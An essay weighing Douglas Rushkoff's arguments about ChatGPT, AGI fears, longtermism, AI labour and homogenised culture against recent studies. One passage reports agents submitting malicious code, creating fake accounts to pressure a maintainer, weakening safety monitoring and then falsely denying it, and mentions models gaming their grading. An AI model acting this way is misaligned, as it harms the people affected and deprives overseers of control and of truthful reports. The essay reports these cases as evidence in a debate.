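# Douglas Rushkoff on ChatGPT, generative AI and fears of AGI

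## Who is Douglas Rushkoff, and how does he think about machines like ChatGPT?

Douglas Rushkoff (born 1961) is an American media theorist and a professor at Queens College, part of the City University of New York. He has written about the internet since the early 1990s, first as an enthusiast and later as a critic of the companies that came to dominate it. Since December 2022 he has also written about ChatGPT, a chatbot OpenAI had released a few weeks earlier. ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Its makers then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks.

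OpenAI and several of its competitors aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of intellectual work. Some of the people building it warn of existential risk, the possibility that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose control over its future. Rushkoff thinks these warnings reveal more about the people who give them than about the software. Before ChatGPT existed, he already believed that every medium shapes the people who use it, and that the richest people in technology hope to use their money to escape the damage their businesses do.

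### From *Cyberia* to *Survival of the Richest*

In 1992 Rushkoff signed a contract for *Cyberia*, a book about the West Coast subcultures, many of them psychedelic, that had grown up around early computer networks. His publisher cancelled it the next year because, as he recalls in Bell and Chaplin (2025), *Douglas Rushkoff on Being the Intellectual Dominatrix of Billionaire Tech Bros*, they expected the internet to be over by the time the book came out. Another publisher released it in 1994. Rushkoff belonged to the scene he described and shared its hope that networks would release a collective human imagination. In Gizmodo's *Douglas Rushkoff Knows He Fucked Up*, he admits that he now feels responsible for having encouraged everyone else to join.

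Rushkoff explains what went wrong in political terms. He told Gizmodo that the ravers and hackers wanted government off the net and did not see that this would leave Amazon and Facebook unrestricted too. He was harsher in his interview with Hendrix (2022), *Douglas Rushkoff on the Escape Fantasies of the Tech Billionaires*, where he called the pioneers of the 1990s, himself included, scouts for the businesspeople who took over the net.

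The later books follow from that disappointment. *Coercion* (1999) looked at how salesmen, casinos and cults persuade people, and how companies would automate the same techniques online. *Program or Be Programmed* (2010) offered ten commands for living with digital technology. *Team Human*, a podcast and a book, defends human solidarity against technologies that isolate people. *Survival of the Richest* (2022) criticized the technology industry's leaders and their beliefs. Interviewers still introduce Rushkoff as a futurist, though according to Bell and Chaplin he prefers "presentist".

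### Program or be programmed

Rushkoff builds on the work of Marshall McLuhan, the Canadian theorist who held that a medium's form changes people more than its content does. Rushkoff told Gizmodo that he meant the title of his book *Program or Be Programmed* as an argument for the liberal arts, though many readers took it as advice to learn coding. He thinks some programming helps, if only to know how an if-then statement works, but that it matters most to recognise the biases of the media one uses and to remember that somebody designed a feed to show what it does.

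Rushkoff has a feedback loop in mind. A television advertisement is the same for every viewer, but an interactive one can change with each person's response, showing them a stronger version of whatever held their attention last time. He described this in 1999 and expected it to turn people into more extreme versions of themselves. He now thinks AI at least makes the loop easy to notice, because people readily imagine an AI doing something to them but would never imagine a news feed doing so. A later edition of the book adds an eleventh command for the AI era, "Value the human".

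He also told Gizmodo that AI systems have no agenda of their own and carry out the agenda of an investor like Peter Thiel or of Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. This is a different complaint from McLuhan's. A better owner would solve the problem if the owner's aims do the damage, but not if the loop itself does, because then even a chatbot run by a charity would be harmful. Rushkoff seems to have noticed the difficulty. He told Hendrix that he had first planned to blame capitalism for technology's troubles, but decided while writing *Survival of the Richest* that it was only part of the cause. Finance already piled shares on top of markets and derivatives on top of shares, and digital technology, which scales at almost no cost, let it do this on a much larger scale. This answer is sensible, but it leaves unclear how much of any particular harm would remain if the owner changed.

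### The bunker and the Mindset

His idea about escape came from a speaking engagement, which Chao's *Douglas Rushkoff ’83 Explains the Post-Apocalyptic Plans of the Rich* (2022) dates to 2017. Rushkoff first told the story the following year in the essay *Survival of the Richest*, which went viral and grew into a book of the same name. He retold it at greater length in *Step this way and escape the apocalypse* (2022).

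Rushkoff had agreed to speak at a remote resort on the future of technology for about half his annual salary. His audience was five wealthy men from hedge funds and technology investing, who sat down at his table and asked him questions, at first about bitcoin and virtual reality, then about whether New Zealand or Alaska would suffer less from climate change. The chief executive of a brokerage house had nearly finished building an underground bunker. He wanted to know how to keep authority over his guards once money was worthless after "the event", the group's term for whatever collapse, virus or hack brings everything down. The men considered combination locks on the food supply, disciplinary collars for the guards, and robots to replace them. Rushkoff advised them to start treating their guards as friends now, and they rolled their eyes.

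He concluded that they were working on what he calls the insulation equation, which asks whether they could earn enough to insulate themselves from the reality they were creating by earning it. He calls the belief that they could "The Mindset". In *‘We will coup whoever we want!’* (2023), an essay for the *Guardian*, he defines it as the belief that with enough money a person can escape the harms done in making it, and that with enough genius and technology a few people can rise above ordinary mortals. *Escape Fantasies of the Tech Billionaires* (2022), his announcement of the book, gives a longer list of its elements, including a faith in technical solutions, a habit of seeing human relationships as markets, and a fear of nature and women.

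The bunker story is limited evidence. Rushkoff is its only source, and he doesn't name the five men. A review in The Conversation goes beyond his account by calling all five billionaires, when he says only that at least two were. More importantly, the men were investors with private shelters, so their fears alone tell us little about the people who run AI companies. That connection depends on the examples in the *Guardian* essay.

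They do so unevenly. Thiel planned a 193-hectare retreat in New Zealand, with a spa and a library, until the authorities refused it on environmental grounds. That is plainly an escape, and Elon Musk's projected city of a million people on Mars can pass for one too. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, imagines trillions of people living in space colonies, but by Rushkoff's own account the colonists would also harvest resources for those who stay on Earth. Zuckerberg's entry is chiefly about his admiration for the emperor Augustus, which has more to do with ruling people than with leaving them. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI and the only one in the list whose main business is AI, gets one sentence, about wanting to upload his consciousness to the cloud. The essay makes a fair case that some very rich men entertain grandiose plans, but it shows much less about how those plans affect the way anyone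 builds a chatbot.

Rushkoff also sees the Mindset in people who aren't billionaires. He told Hendrix that after he was mugged at gunpoint outside his Brooklyn apartment, he posted a warning to a neighbourhood email list. The first two replies came from people angry that he had named the street, which might lower the value of their homes. He said this was the Mindset too. The example makes the idea more believable as a description of how people behave under financial pressure, but a concept that covers both a Mars colony and worries about home values in Brooklyn is hard to test.

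He is also loose with the movements he attaches to it. Transhumanism aims to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, for instance by ending ageing or copying a mind to a computer, and it does fit the escape plans he describes. Effective altruists use evidence and reasoning to find where money and work do the most good. Many of them also hold longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future, including the lives of people not yet born, is a key moral priority of our time. Neither effective altruism nor longtermism commits anyone to abandoning the rest of humanity. When Rushkoff brings up effective altruism in the *Guardian*, he complains instead that billionaires give to organisations they control, whereas earlier industrialists gave to hospitals and universities.

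### ChatGPT on CNN

In December 2022, CNN interviewed Rushkoff and asked him what the dangers of ChatGPT were. He quietly typed the question into ChatGPT and read its reply on air as his own. The reply was a bland list that included warnings about fake news and the loss of personal connection in customer service. His interviewers seemed satisfied, and he then told them that ChatGPT had written it.

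In *The Medium is the Message* (2022), the essay he published about the episode, he asks whether the deception mattered, and answers that it depends on what people want from each other. He expects convincing fakes to do less harm than others fear, because they return the public to the age of print, when anyone could set a lie in the same typeface as the truth. Readers then had to judge the institution behind the page, and they can do so again. He deals with students who may have had a machine write their papers in much the same spirit, by talking with each of them for five minutes instead of paying for detection software. As for art, someone looking at a Van Gogh is in touch with the man who painted it. CNN, he reports, still wanted to know what he really thought, since only another human being can believably offer comfort or provoke concern. "It's never about the information," he writes;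 what counts is the presence of the other person. (The essay also lists costs of AI in labour, energy and minerals.)

The episode does not quite support that conclusion. While Rushkoff was answering, his presence made a machine's words acceptable, and his interviewers could not tell the difference. His reputation mattered only once he confessed. Seeing a person speak is therefore a weak guide to where the words come from unless the speaker is honest about it, which is more a reason for disclosure rules than for confidence.

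Later experiments also count against the idea that people listen properly only to people. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed a matter of taste, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some were told they were talking to a chatbot and others that they were talking to a person, but an LLM wrote all the replies. Those who believed they were talking to a machine argued back less and changed their minds more. They saw little point in trying to convince something that could not really hold an opinion. Rushkoff is right that people treat a human partner differently, but in these studies they did so by arguing more.

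### Missionaries and conquistadors

By February 2023 he had become more worried. *How We Taught Technology to Program Humans* (2023) compares social media to the Catholic missions in Spain's American empire. The missionaries converted people and, in effect, studied them, and the soldiers who followed used what the missionaries had learned. In Rushkoff's comparison, Facebook, Amazon and Google were the missionaries, selling the public on digital life and gathering its data, and OpenAI, DeepMind and Facebook's AI division are the conquistadors. He had tried an early version of the comparison on Hendrix five months before. The two groups overlap more than the comparison implies, since Google already owned DeepMind.

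Rushkoff argues that companies hold years of personal data and know a good deal about behavioural psychology, and that a chatbot that seems alive can arouse pity, guilt or desire. In his view, whoever instructs the chatbot can then use those feelings to steer the user. He adds that if machines now pass for human in conversation, this may be less because they have become more human than because people have become more programmable. He wants more people to build AI systems that assist human choice, and does not conclude that people should reject AI.

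The evidence supports Rushkoff on the narrow question of whether chatbots can change minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The AI systems moved opinion 4.6 points more than elite debaters, including world champions, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. In the fourth, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and talking to a canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

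Rushkoff's account of how the AI persuaded people fares worse. The AI wrote 294 words per reply to the debaters' 54 and made far more factual claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human length and typing speed, its lead over debaters who had trained against it disappeared. Participants found this slower version more humanlike, yet it persuaded them less, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the AI persuaded people by seeming alive. The stock of personal data may also matter less than he supposes. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, reports that in an earlier study of more than 42,000 people, tailoring replies to a person's attitudes and demographics added little. Rushkoff gets some support from the finding that people rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers, and more from the finding that they could barely tell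 its false claims from its true ones.

He was writing about hidden steering, though, and these conversations were open attempts to persuade. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) comes much closer to his scenario. Some of the study's 3,160 participants got a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 after a single openly persuasive conversation. But when Hackenburg and colleagues went back to their participants five to ten months after open persuasion, an effect of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for AI persuasion outside experiments and found no evidence of it.

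Chatbots are most persuasive with someone who will argue politics with them for a quarter of an hour, whereas Rushkoff's conquistadors are supposed to work unnoticed. The covert experiment does not entirely rule out what he fears, because it covered only one economic policy and measured only opinions. Pity and desire might have more effect on how long people stay with a chatbot, or how much they spend there, than on their opinions, and a company would have good reason to care about both time and spending.

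His remedy has held up better than his account of the mechanism. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a general warning, read before the conversation, made participants harder to persuade. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) showed some participants the chatbot's persuasive aim and its word-for-word instructions, which also reduced persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues note from earlier work that merely labelling a message as AI-generated does not seem to help. People apparently need to know what the machine is meant to get them to do, which is close to what Rushkoff meant in 2010 by learning to see the program.

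## Why does he say that fear of AGI reveals more about tech leaders than about AI?

In May 2023, when AI executives had begun to warn publicly that their work could cause human extinction, Rushkoff told the *Guardian* that their torment was "kind of fun to see". He said they feared that their AIs would be "as mean to them as they've been to us", in remarks that CleanTechnica (2023) reprinted on 30 May. That same day, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority.

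Rushkoff explains the fear as projection by people who grew rich by steering their users and now imagine something cleverer steering them. This explanation is more convincing if one shares his view of AI. *Douglas Rushkoff Doesn’t Want to Talk About AI* (2024), an episode of the podcast *Machines Like Us*, introduces him as someone who thinks generative AI has more in common with radio or television than with fire or electricity. Nobody fears that a television will seize power, so if AI is a similar medium, the fear must come from the people who feel it.

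### The founder who deleted his remarks

Rushkoff's main evidence is a story, and he told a version of it before ChatGPT came out. In *Going Meta* (2022), he wrote that a tech billionaire had asked to keep some comments about AI off the record, so that future AIs would not read the book and mark him as an enemy.

*Is AI the next Dumbwaiter?* (2025) has a longer story of the same kind. At a private retreat, the co-founder of a social media app warned Rushkoff that his writing could get him into trouble with the AIs, which might one day be in charge and look up what Rushkoff had said about them. The founder had removed everything negative about AI from his own public comments and kept the subject out of his email. When Rushkoff asked whether machines that clever wouldn't draw conclusions from the gaps, the man's jaw dropped. Rushkoff told the story again at the Techonomy 25 conference, where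 Worth recorded slightly different dialogue.

Rushkoff is the only source for this, as he is for the bunker story, and the two unnamed men may even be the same person. The reviewer for The Conversation complained that he hasn't interviewed the billionaires he writes about and doesn't really know what motivates them. A chance conversation at a retreat answers only a small part of that complaint.

Rushkoff's reading of the fear has also shifted. In 2022 he thought the billionaires dreaded AI because it was the one thing that could rise above them, as they had risen above everyone else. By 2025 he thought the founder expected AI to do to him what his industry had done to its users. He added that the man "may be right", since the systems learn from the data and methods of companies such as Facebook and Google. That turns a remark about one man's conscience into a prediction that AI systems built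 from the tools used to manipulate people will manipulate people too. This is a large concession, because if the prediction is correct, the founder's fear does reveal something about AI.

Even without the concession, a motive for holding a belief does not show that the belief is false. A burglar may fit good locks because he assumes that others steal as he does, and he would be right that some do. Projection also explains some fears of AI much better than others. It fits the founder, who expected to be singled out for punishment, but it fits less well with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's best-known scenario, in which a machine told to make paperclips uses up everything on Earth, including people, because nothing in its goal gives it a reason to spare them. Rushkoff could fairly answer that this machine behaves very like a company maximising profit, but the likeness does not settle whether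 anyone could build such a machine or control it.

Many of the people who warn about AGI have no users to feel guilty about. Nate Soares runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that sells no AI products, and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. The host of a Carnegie Endowment podcast summed up Soares's position as a demand for a binding international freeze on most advanced AI research. The institute has some connection to the world Rushkoff describes, since Peter Thiel was an early donor, but a freeze would wreck the businesses of the people Rushkoff accuses. Rushkoff evidently thinks Soares's case deserves a hearing, because he had him on his own podcast, Team Human. The notes to that episode, *Will AI Kill Us for the Lulz?*, list catastrophic outcomes and the possibility that AI development will outrun human control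 among the subjects they discussed.

Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer training AI from human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to *Forbes Australia*, the worry is that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading. People can check whether this is happening without knowing anything about Christiano's state of mind.

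AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, have already shown some of the relevant behaviour. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. In October, OpenAI described agents that had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, one of which then falsely denied doing so. Neither case came close to a takeover, but both involved actions that a radio could not take.

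### Longtermism and the child at the data centre

Rushkoff's criticism of longtermism also predates ChatGPT. In a 2022 podcast from the Post Carbon Institute, he and the host treated it as a denial of death, the body and responsibility. In an interview on the website Resilience, he described it as an example of an "almost quasi-fascist" belief that ends justify means. By February 2023 he was describing the builders of AI as, among other things, effective altruists who regard humanity as the "disposable larval stage" of a post-human empire.

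He makes the case most fully in *Summer of Ludd and the New Presentist Activism* (July 2026), an essay named after a festival in New York's East Village. He had been invited to debate William MacAskill, the Oxford philosopher who co-founded effective altruism, but declined because he couldn't justify the time and travel. He instead wrote down what the invitation had made him think about, so the essay includes no reply to his argument.

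He begins with effective altruism, which he describes as judging actions by their calculated future effects instead of by one's ethics in the moment. He says longtermism is the philosophy driving AI acceleration, the position that AI should develop as fast as possible. He argues that if trillions of future beings count, a few billion living ones matter very little, and that the theory has no principle for limiting the sacrifices.

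He then turns to France in 1952, when Albert Camus broke with Jean-Paul Sartre. In Rushkoff's telling, Sartre and the Marxists accepted that people would die in a revolution because they believed history was leading to a better future. Camus replied that any system which subordinates living people to a hypothetical future has already gone wrong. Rushkoff applies the quarrel to AI by asking whether one child should die of thirst today if the data centre that uses her drinking water could save ten children from thirst tomorrow. He says this is the argument for AI acceleration "made plain".

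Finally, Rushkoff turns to the accelerationists' argument that if they don't build the technology, somebody else will. He cites Sam Altman on competition with China, and Mechanize, a startup that wants to automate the whole economy and says the only choice is whether to hasten the revolution or wait for others to start it. He likens this to the old defence of the Soviet camps, that nobody is to blame for an inevitable outcome.

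The moral argument is better than the causal one. Longtermist arithmetic, taken at face value, usually favours delay. Bostrom calculated this in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). Suppose a civilisation could flourish for a billion years. A one-year delay loses a billionth of the total, while lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point gains a hundredth of it, so that reduction in risk would justify a delay of up to 10 million years. Anyone who accepts those figures and thinks slower development would be even slightly safer should want to slow down. MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) likewise treats advanced AI as one of the main threats to the long-run future.

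But the same calculation also shows why Rushkoff is uneasy. If a tiny cut in risk is worth 10 million years, it can also outweigh nearly any harm to people living now. Longtermists have seen this problem, and MacAskill's book warns against calculations that justify harmful acts by their good results. Rushkoff grants that MacAskill "isn't nearly as simplistic as his followers", but he never explains how MacAskill's view differs from theirs or whether his own objection still applies to it.

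His examples don't show longtermism either. The ten children who will be thirsty tomorrow are not distant post-humans, and any government faces the same kind of choice when it builds a dam. He doesn't name an actual data centre that involves such a choice. The appeal to China is about rivalry between states, and Mechanize's argument is about inevitability. Someone who cared nothing for future generations could make both arguments.

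Prominent accelerationists regard the longtermists as opponents. The investor Marc Andreessen put "existential risk" on a list of enemy ideas in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), and the name of the effective accelerationism movement is a jibe at effective altruism.

The evidence does support a more modest claim, that a belief about the far future seems to have sped up AI development. The communication scholar Asher Kessler traces longtermism to Bostrom's philosophy, effective altruism and the talk of Silicon Valley, and treats it as one source of Big Tech's ideology. AI companies also received money through these connections. Open Philanthropy, a funder close to effective altruism, granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX put about $500 million into Anthropic before the exchange collapsed. Some people who feared powerful AI therefore helped to pay for it, hoping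 that careful developers would build it first. This would have been a better example for Rushkoff than the child and the data centre.

Rushkoff says effective altruists don't know the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit, but Parfit is a weak choice to cite against them. The closing pages of Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) compare peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because the second war would also end everything humanity might have gone on to do. Longtermists have relied on that comparison ever since. Bernard Williams, whom Rushkoff also cites, is a much better choice, since he objected to utilitarianism for asking people to set aside the commitments that make their lives their own.

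The case for worrying about AI can be made without counting future people. Eight billion people are alive, so a one per cent chance of killing them all amounts to an expected 80 million deaths. Christiano's three years would fall within the lifetimes of almost everyone who heard him. If Camus's refusal to gamble with living people applies to AI at all, it applies to that gamble. But caring only about the living doesn't automatically favour caution. A ten-year delay would harm a patient whose disease has no treatment more than it would harm humanity's distant descendants, and accelerationists often make this argument.

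Rushkoff is right that inevitability is a poor excuse. A company that builds something dangerous is responsible for doing so, even if it expects that a rival would otherwise build it. But Rushkoff also appeals to inevitability. In his September 2026 essay *Embracing Apocalypse*, he writes that he has accepted "the inevitability of collapse", and he recommends caring for the people nearby over strategies to prevent collapse. His conclusion is kinder than Mechanize's, but he too treats a contestable prediction as settled and uses it to decide how much effort prevention deserves.

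### What distracts from what?

Critics of AI companies often say that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms already under way. Rushkoff made a different version of this argument in December 2022, without mentioning extinction. He wrote that questions about "human replacement", the idea that AI will soon take over from workers and from people generally, distract from the labour, money and materials that AI requires. He thought these questions also made the industry's commercial future look inevitable.

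Rushkoff (2026), in *The Internet Felt Like This in 1994*, comes closer to the familiar complaint. He praises Anthropic for refusing to join the US government's military and surveillance work, and says he is "less afraid of a rogue AI than I am a rogue president", adding a dozen rogue tech billionaires to the comparison. He ranks the two dangers but doesn't claim that either one hides the other. They are also harder to separate than the comparison suggests, because a government that removes a model's safeguards to use it against citizens makes both more likely.

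Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the common complaint that warnings of AI catastrophe distract people from the technology's immediate harms. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), they ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present effects on society or stressed its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but did not change how much they worried about immediate harms. In every condition, participants worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

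This is good evidence against distraction in public opinion. But people can worry about two things at once more easily than institutions can give time or money to both. A survey experiment cannot show what happens to lawmakers' time, research money or newspaper space, and reading a few headlines is much less exposure than years of coverage. Hoes and Gilardi also did not test Rushkoff's claim, which was about replacement and the hidden costs of AI.

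Jarvis (2026), in *A glossary for AI cultists vs. us*, endorses *Politico*'s account of the American midterm elections of November 2026, in which "safety hawks, populists, and child-safety advocates" joined forces against AI companies and their data centres. In that election, at least, people with distant fears about AI campaigned on the same side as people with immediate ones.

### Marketing, rules and China

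Jeff Jarvis, a media critic and one of Rushkoff's closest allies on this subject, believes that AI's leaders deliberately use words like "safety" and "doom" in private senses to confuse the public. By his account, they claim that their technology could destroy humanity and conclude that they should have unfettered control of it. Rushkoff has said something similar. The notes to *Gary Marcus*, a 2023 episode of Team Human, describe a monologue on why the warnings "feel more like a coordinated money grab".

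That is hard to reconcile with projection. A man who secretly purges his email because he fears a future AI isn't advertising, and advertising doesn't require fear. Some leaders may be afraid and others advertising, but the argument then has to identify which are which, and neither Rushkoff nor Jarvis does so. Jarvis's glossary also counts Yudkowsky as a prophet of doom, while reporting that he wants all AI stopped until people are ready for it, which would make no sense as a sales pitch.

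Companies' public demands about regulation should be firmer evidence of their motives. In *Artificial Creativity*, Rushkoff (2024) argued that AI makes the output of every firm that uses it alike, so firms can profit only by controlling the whole market. He said this was why the companies were asking for "regulation" that would lock in the existing ones. A year later, he described tech leaders as arguing for "total deregulation", and in July 2026 he wrote that Altman had won deregulation by warning that China would otherwise get there first.

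Altman did change his position. In May 2023 he told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models. Licensing is a well-known way to keep competitors out, though he also asked Congress not to burden smaller companies and open-source developers. Two years later, at a Senate hearing on the race with China, he said requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

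It is less clear that he won. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI in January 2025, months before that second hearing, and for his own reasons. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws, the sort of relief the industry had wanted. California passed a safety law for the largest developers that September.

Rushkoff's two statements are consistent if the companies want rules that hamper rivals when regulation looks likely and no rules when it doesn't. Large firms plausibly behave this way, but this explanation treats both asking for regulation and opposing it as proof of greed, so nothing a company asks for could be evidence against his view. A fairer test is whether a company supports a rule that applies to it but exempts its smaller competitors. Anthropic did so when it endorsed the California law, although the law mostly required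 safety practices and disclosures that the company said it already followed, so it had little to change.

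## What does he say generative AI does to work, money and culture, and is he right?

In December 2022, when ChatGPT was new, Rushkoff doubted that it would replace many people. He recalled that Photoshop had once seemed likely to put designers out of business, until everyone learned to recognise the work of amateurs "being led by the software". He now thinks that AI does take people's jobs, but he still denies that it gets rid of the work.

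### The dumbwaiter

Rushkoff compares AI to the dumbwaiter, a small lift for carrying food between floors, at Thomas Jefferson's house in Virginia, Monticello. In May 2024 he argued that it saved the people Jefferson enslaved no labour and only spared his guests from having to meet them. In his view, a firm that replaces a driver or a lawyer with software still depends on people who mine the metals for the hardware and label the data used to train the software. These people do less skilled work, and the firm's customers never see them.

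The history differs slightly from Rushkoff's account, in a way that mostly supports his argument. According to Monticello's *A Greater Eye to Convenience*, the lifts in the dining-room fireplace carried wine. Enslaved workers carried the food up a narrow, steep staircase and put it on shelves attached to a revolving door, so the lifts did not spare them the climb. Jefferson's motive was less delicate than Rushkoff supposes. Monticello's *Dumbwaiters* quotes Margaret Bayard Smith, who wrote that Jefferson blamed much domestic and public discord on servants repeating what they had overheard at table.

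In July 2025 Rushkoff wrote that for every mortgage actuary who loses a job to AI, there are "probably six kids in the Congo" mining cobalt or molybdenum at gunpoint, and for every graphic designer there are ten women labelling data in a Philippine basement. He gives no source for either ratio. A 2016 Amnesty International report on Congolese cobalt cited a UNICEF estimate that about 40,000 children worked in mines in the south of the country. At six per actuary, that many children would correspond to fewer than 7,000 lost jobs. Children also worked in these mines long before ChatGPT, and most cobalt goes into batteries.

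The labellers are a better example, because AI companies could not have built their chatbots without them. *Time* reported in January 2023 that Kenyan workers hired by OpenAI through a contractor to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. Ten people on those wages together earn less than one American designer, so the ratio isn't absurd on wages alone. But millions of people use a model trained on the same labels. The number of labellers depends on how many models companies train and how they train them, so it does not rise by ten whenever a designer loses a job.

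Some of this work now also pays well. By 2025 AI companies were hiring doctors, lawyers and programmers to write and grade model answers, and Mercor, a firm that recruits them, said it paid its contractors more than $85 an hour on average. These workers are not at the bottom of the chain, though some are presumably teaching software to do their own jobs.

Rushkoff's larger claim, that AI shifts labour more than it replaces it, was easier to believe in 2025. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects, with human judges deciding whether a reasonable client would accept the results. The best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of them. *AI打工大排行* (新智元, 2026), a Chinese news report on a later round, explains that the 240 projects range from architecture to audio production and that the median one took a professional 11.5 hours. By July 2026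 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1 per cent, with the help of a second agent that inspected each piece of work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 a project, about a quarter of the average project's value. In November Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3 per cent.

An agent that can complete four in ten commissions does work that clients would otherwise pay a freelancer to do. The miners and labellers helped make the agent possible, but they have not taken over the freelancer's 11 hours of work. Rushkoff is right that the labour behind AI is easy to overlook, but wrong to treat it as the freelancer's labour moved elsewhere.

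A job still involves more than completing a series of commissions. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the everyday work of Epoch AI, a research organisation. None, including the two in the title, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### Who learns the job?

Rushkoff's argument about beginners is stronger. As a graduate student he summarised and evaluated screenplays for a talent agency, and he says that reading ten a week taught him more about screenwriting than any course at film school. Junior sports reporters used to learn about deadlines and rhythm by turning the overnight scores into sentences. AI now does both tasks. He doesn't miss the drudgery, but he asks how the next generation will become good at anything without it. He points out that surgeons let residents close up after an operation partly because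 residents need to practise their stitches.

Payroll records show something that looks very like this. For *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP covering between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month. They ranked occupations by how much of the work an LLM could do. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the others. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15 per cent.

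Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where AI mainly assists workers.

*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the same research, distinguishes textbook knowledge from knowledge that comes with practice and mentorship. Employment fell among young workers in occupations that rely on the first kind and rose among experienced workers in occupations that rely on the second. If AI is the cause, firms are competing for people who have had an apprenticeship while offering fewer apprenticeships. It can make sense for one firm to save the cost of training and hope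 to hire someone a rival has trained, but this cannot work if every firm does it.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they have not shown that AI is the cause. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the pattern is weaker in national surveys. No one can tell from payroll data whether the screenwriters of 2040 will be worse, either. A beginner may learn something by correcting an AI's summaries, but it is hard to believe they would learn as much as they would by writing them.

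### Does AI write the average?

Rushkoff also thinks that AI makes creative work more ordinary. In 2024 he said that models produce "an approximate average" of the texts and songs they have learned from. If a record producer asks for a guitar solo in the style of Slash, of Guns N' Roses, the result will be more typical of Slash than his own playing is. A year later Rushkoff said that each prompt returns "the most probable completion", so culture reverts to the mean.

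The most probable completion is not an average, however. An LLM assigns a probability to every token, or piece of text, that might come next. Suppose it has to continue "The house stood at the end of the" and only three words are possible: "road" with a probability of 0.5, "lane" with 0.3 and "street" with 0.2. "Road" is the most probable, but no word is the average of the three.

Models usually pick a word at random according to the probabilities, after a setting called temperature has adjusted them, so they don't always choose the most probable word either. Applying a temperature *T* means raising each probability to the power 1/*T*, then dividing by the total so that the results add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5 this means squaring them, which gives 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. Dividing by their sum, 0.38, gives new probabilities of about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. "Road" has become more likely,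 but the model will still write something else about a third of the time. Over ten choices like this one, the chance of getting the most likely word every time is only about 1.5 per cent. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and as the temperature approaches zero, the probability of "road" approaches 1.

Rushkoff has the mechanism wrong, then, but he may still be right about the result, because different words can express the same idea. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, at a temperature of 1, which lets a model choose its words partly at random. The wording varied, but the answers fell into two main groups, a larger one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver. This seems to be partly because people rate the models' answers in a later stage of training and tend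 to prefer familiar ones.

Writing with AI also makes people's work more alike. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found in 2024 that story ideas from an AI improved readers' ratings of individual stories but made the stories more similar to one another. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025), Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha had 118 people in India and the United States write with or without AI suggestions. The suggestions made the Indian participants write more like the Americans. This is more troubling than Rushkoff's Slash solo, because the writers weren't asking to sound like anyone else.

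His own evidence is weaker. Rushkoff once asked an AI to write scenes he had already written for a graphic novel, and one came out almost the same as his. He was disgusted and decided that his scene must have been perfectly average. But he also describes feeding the AI his characters, their histories and his source material, which may be why its scene matched his.

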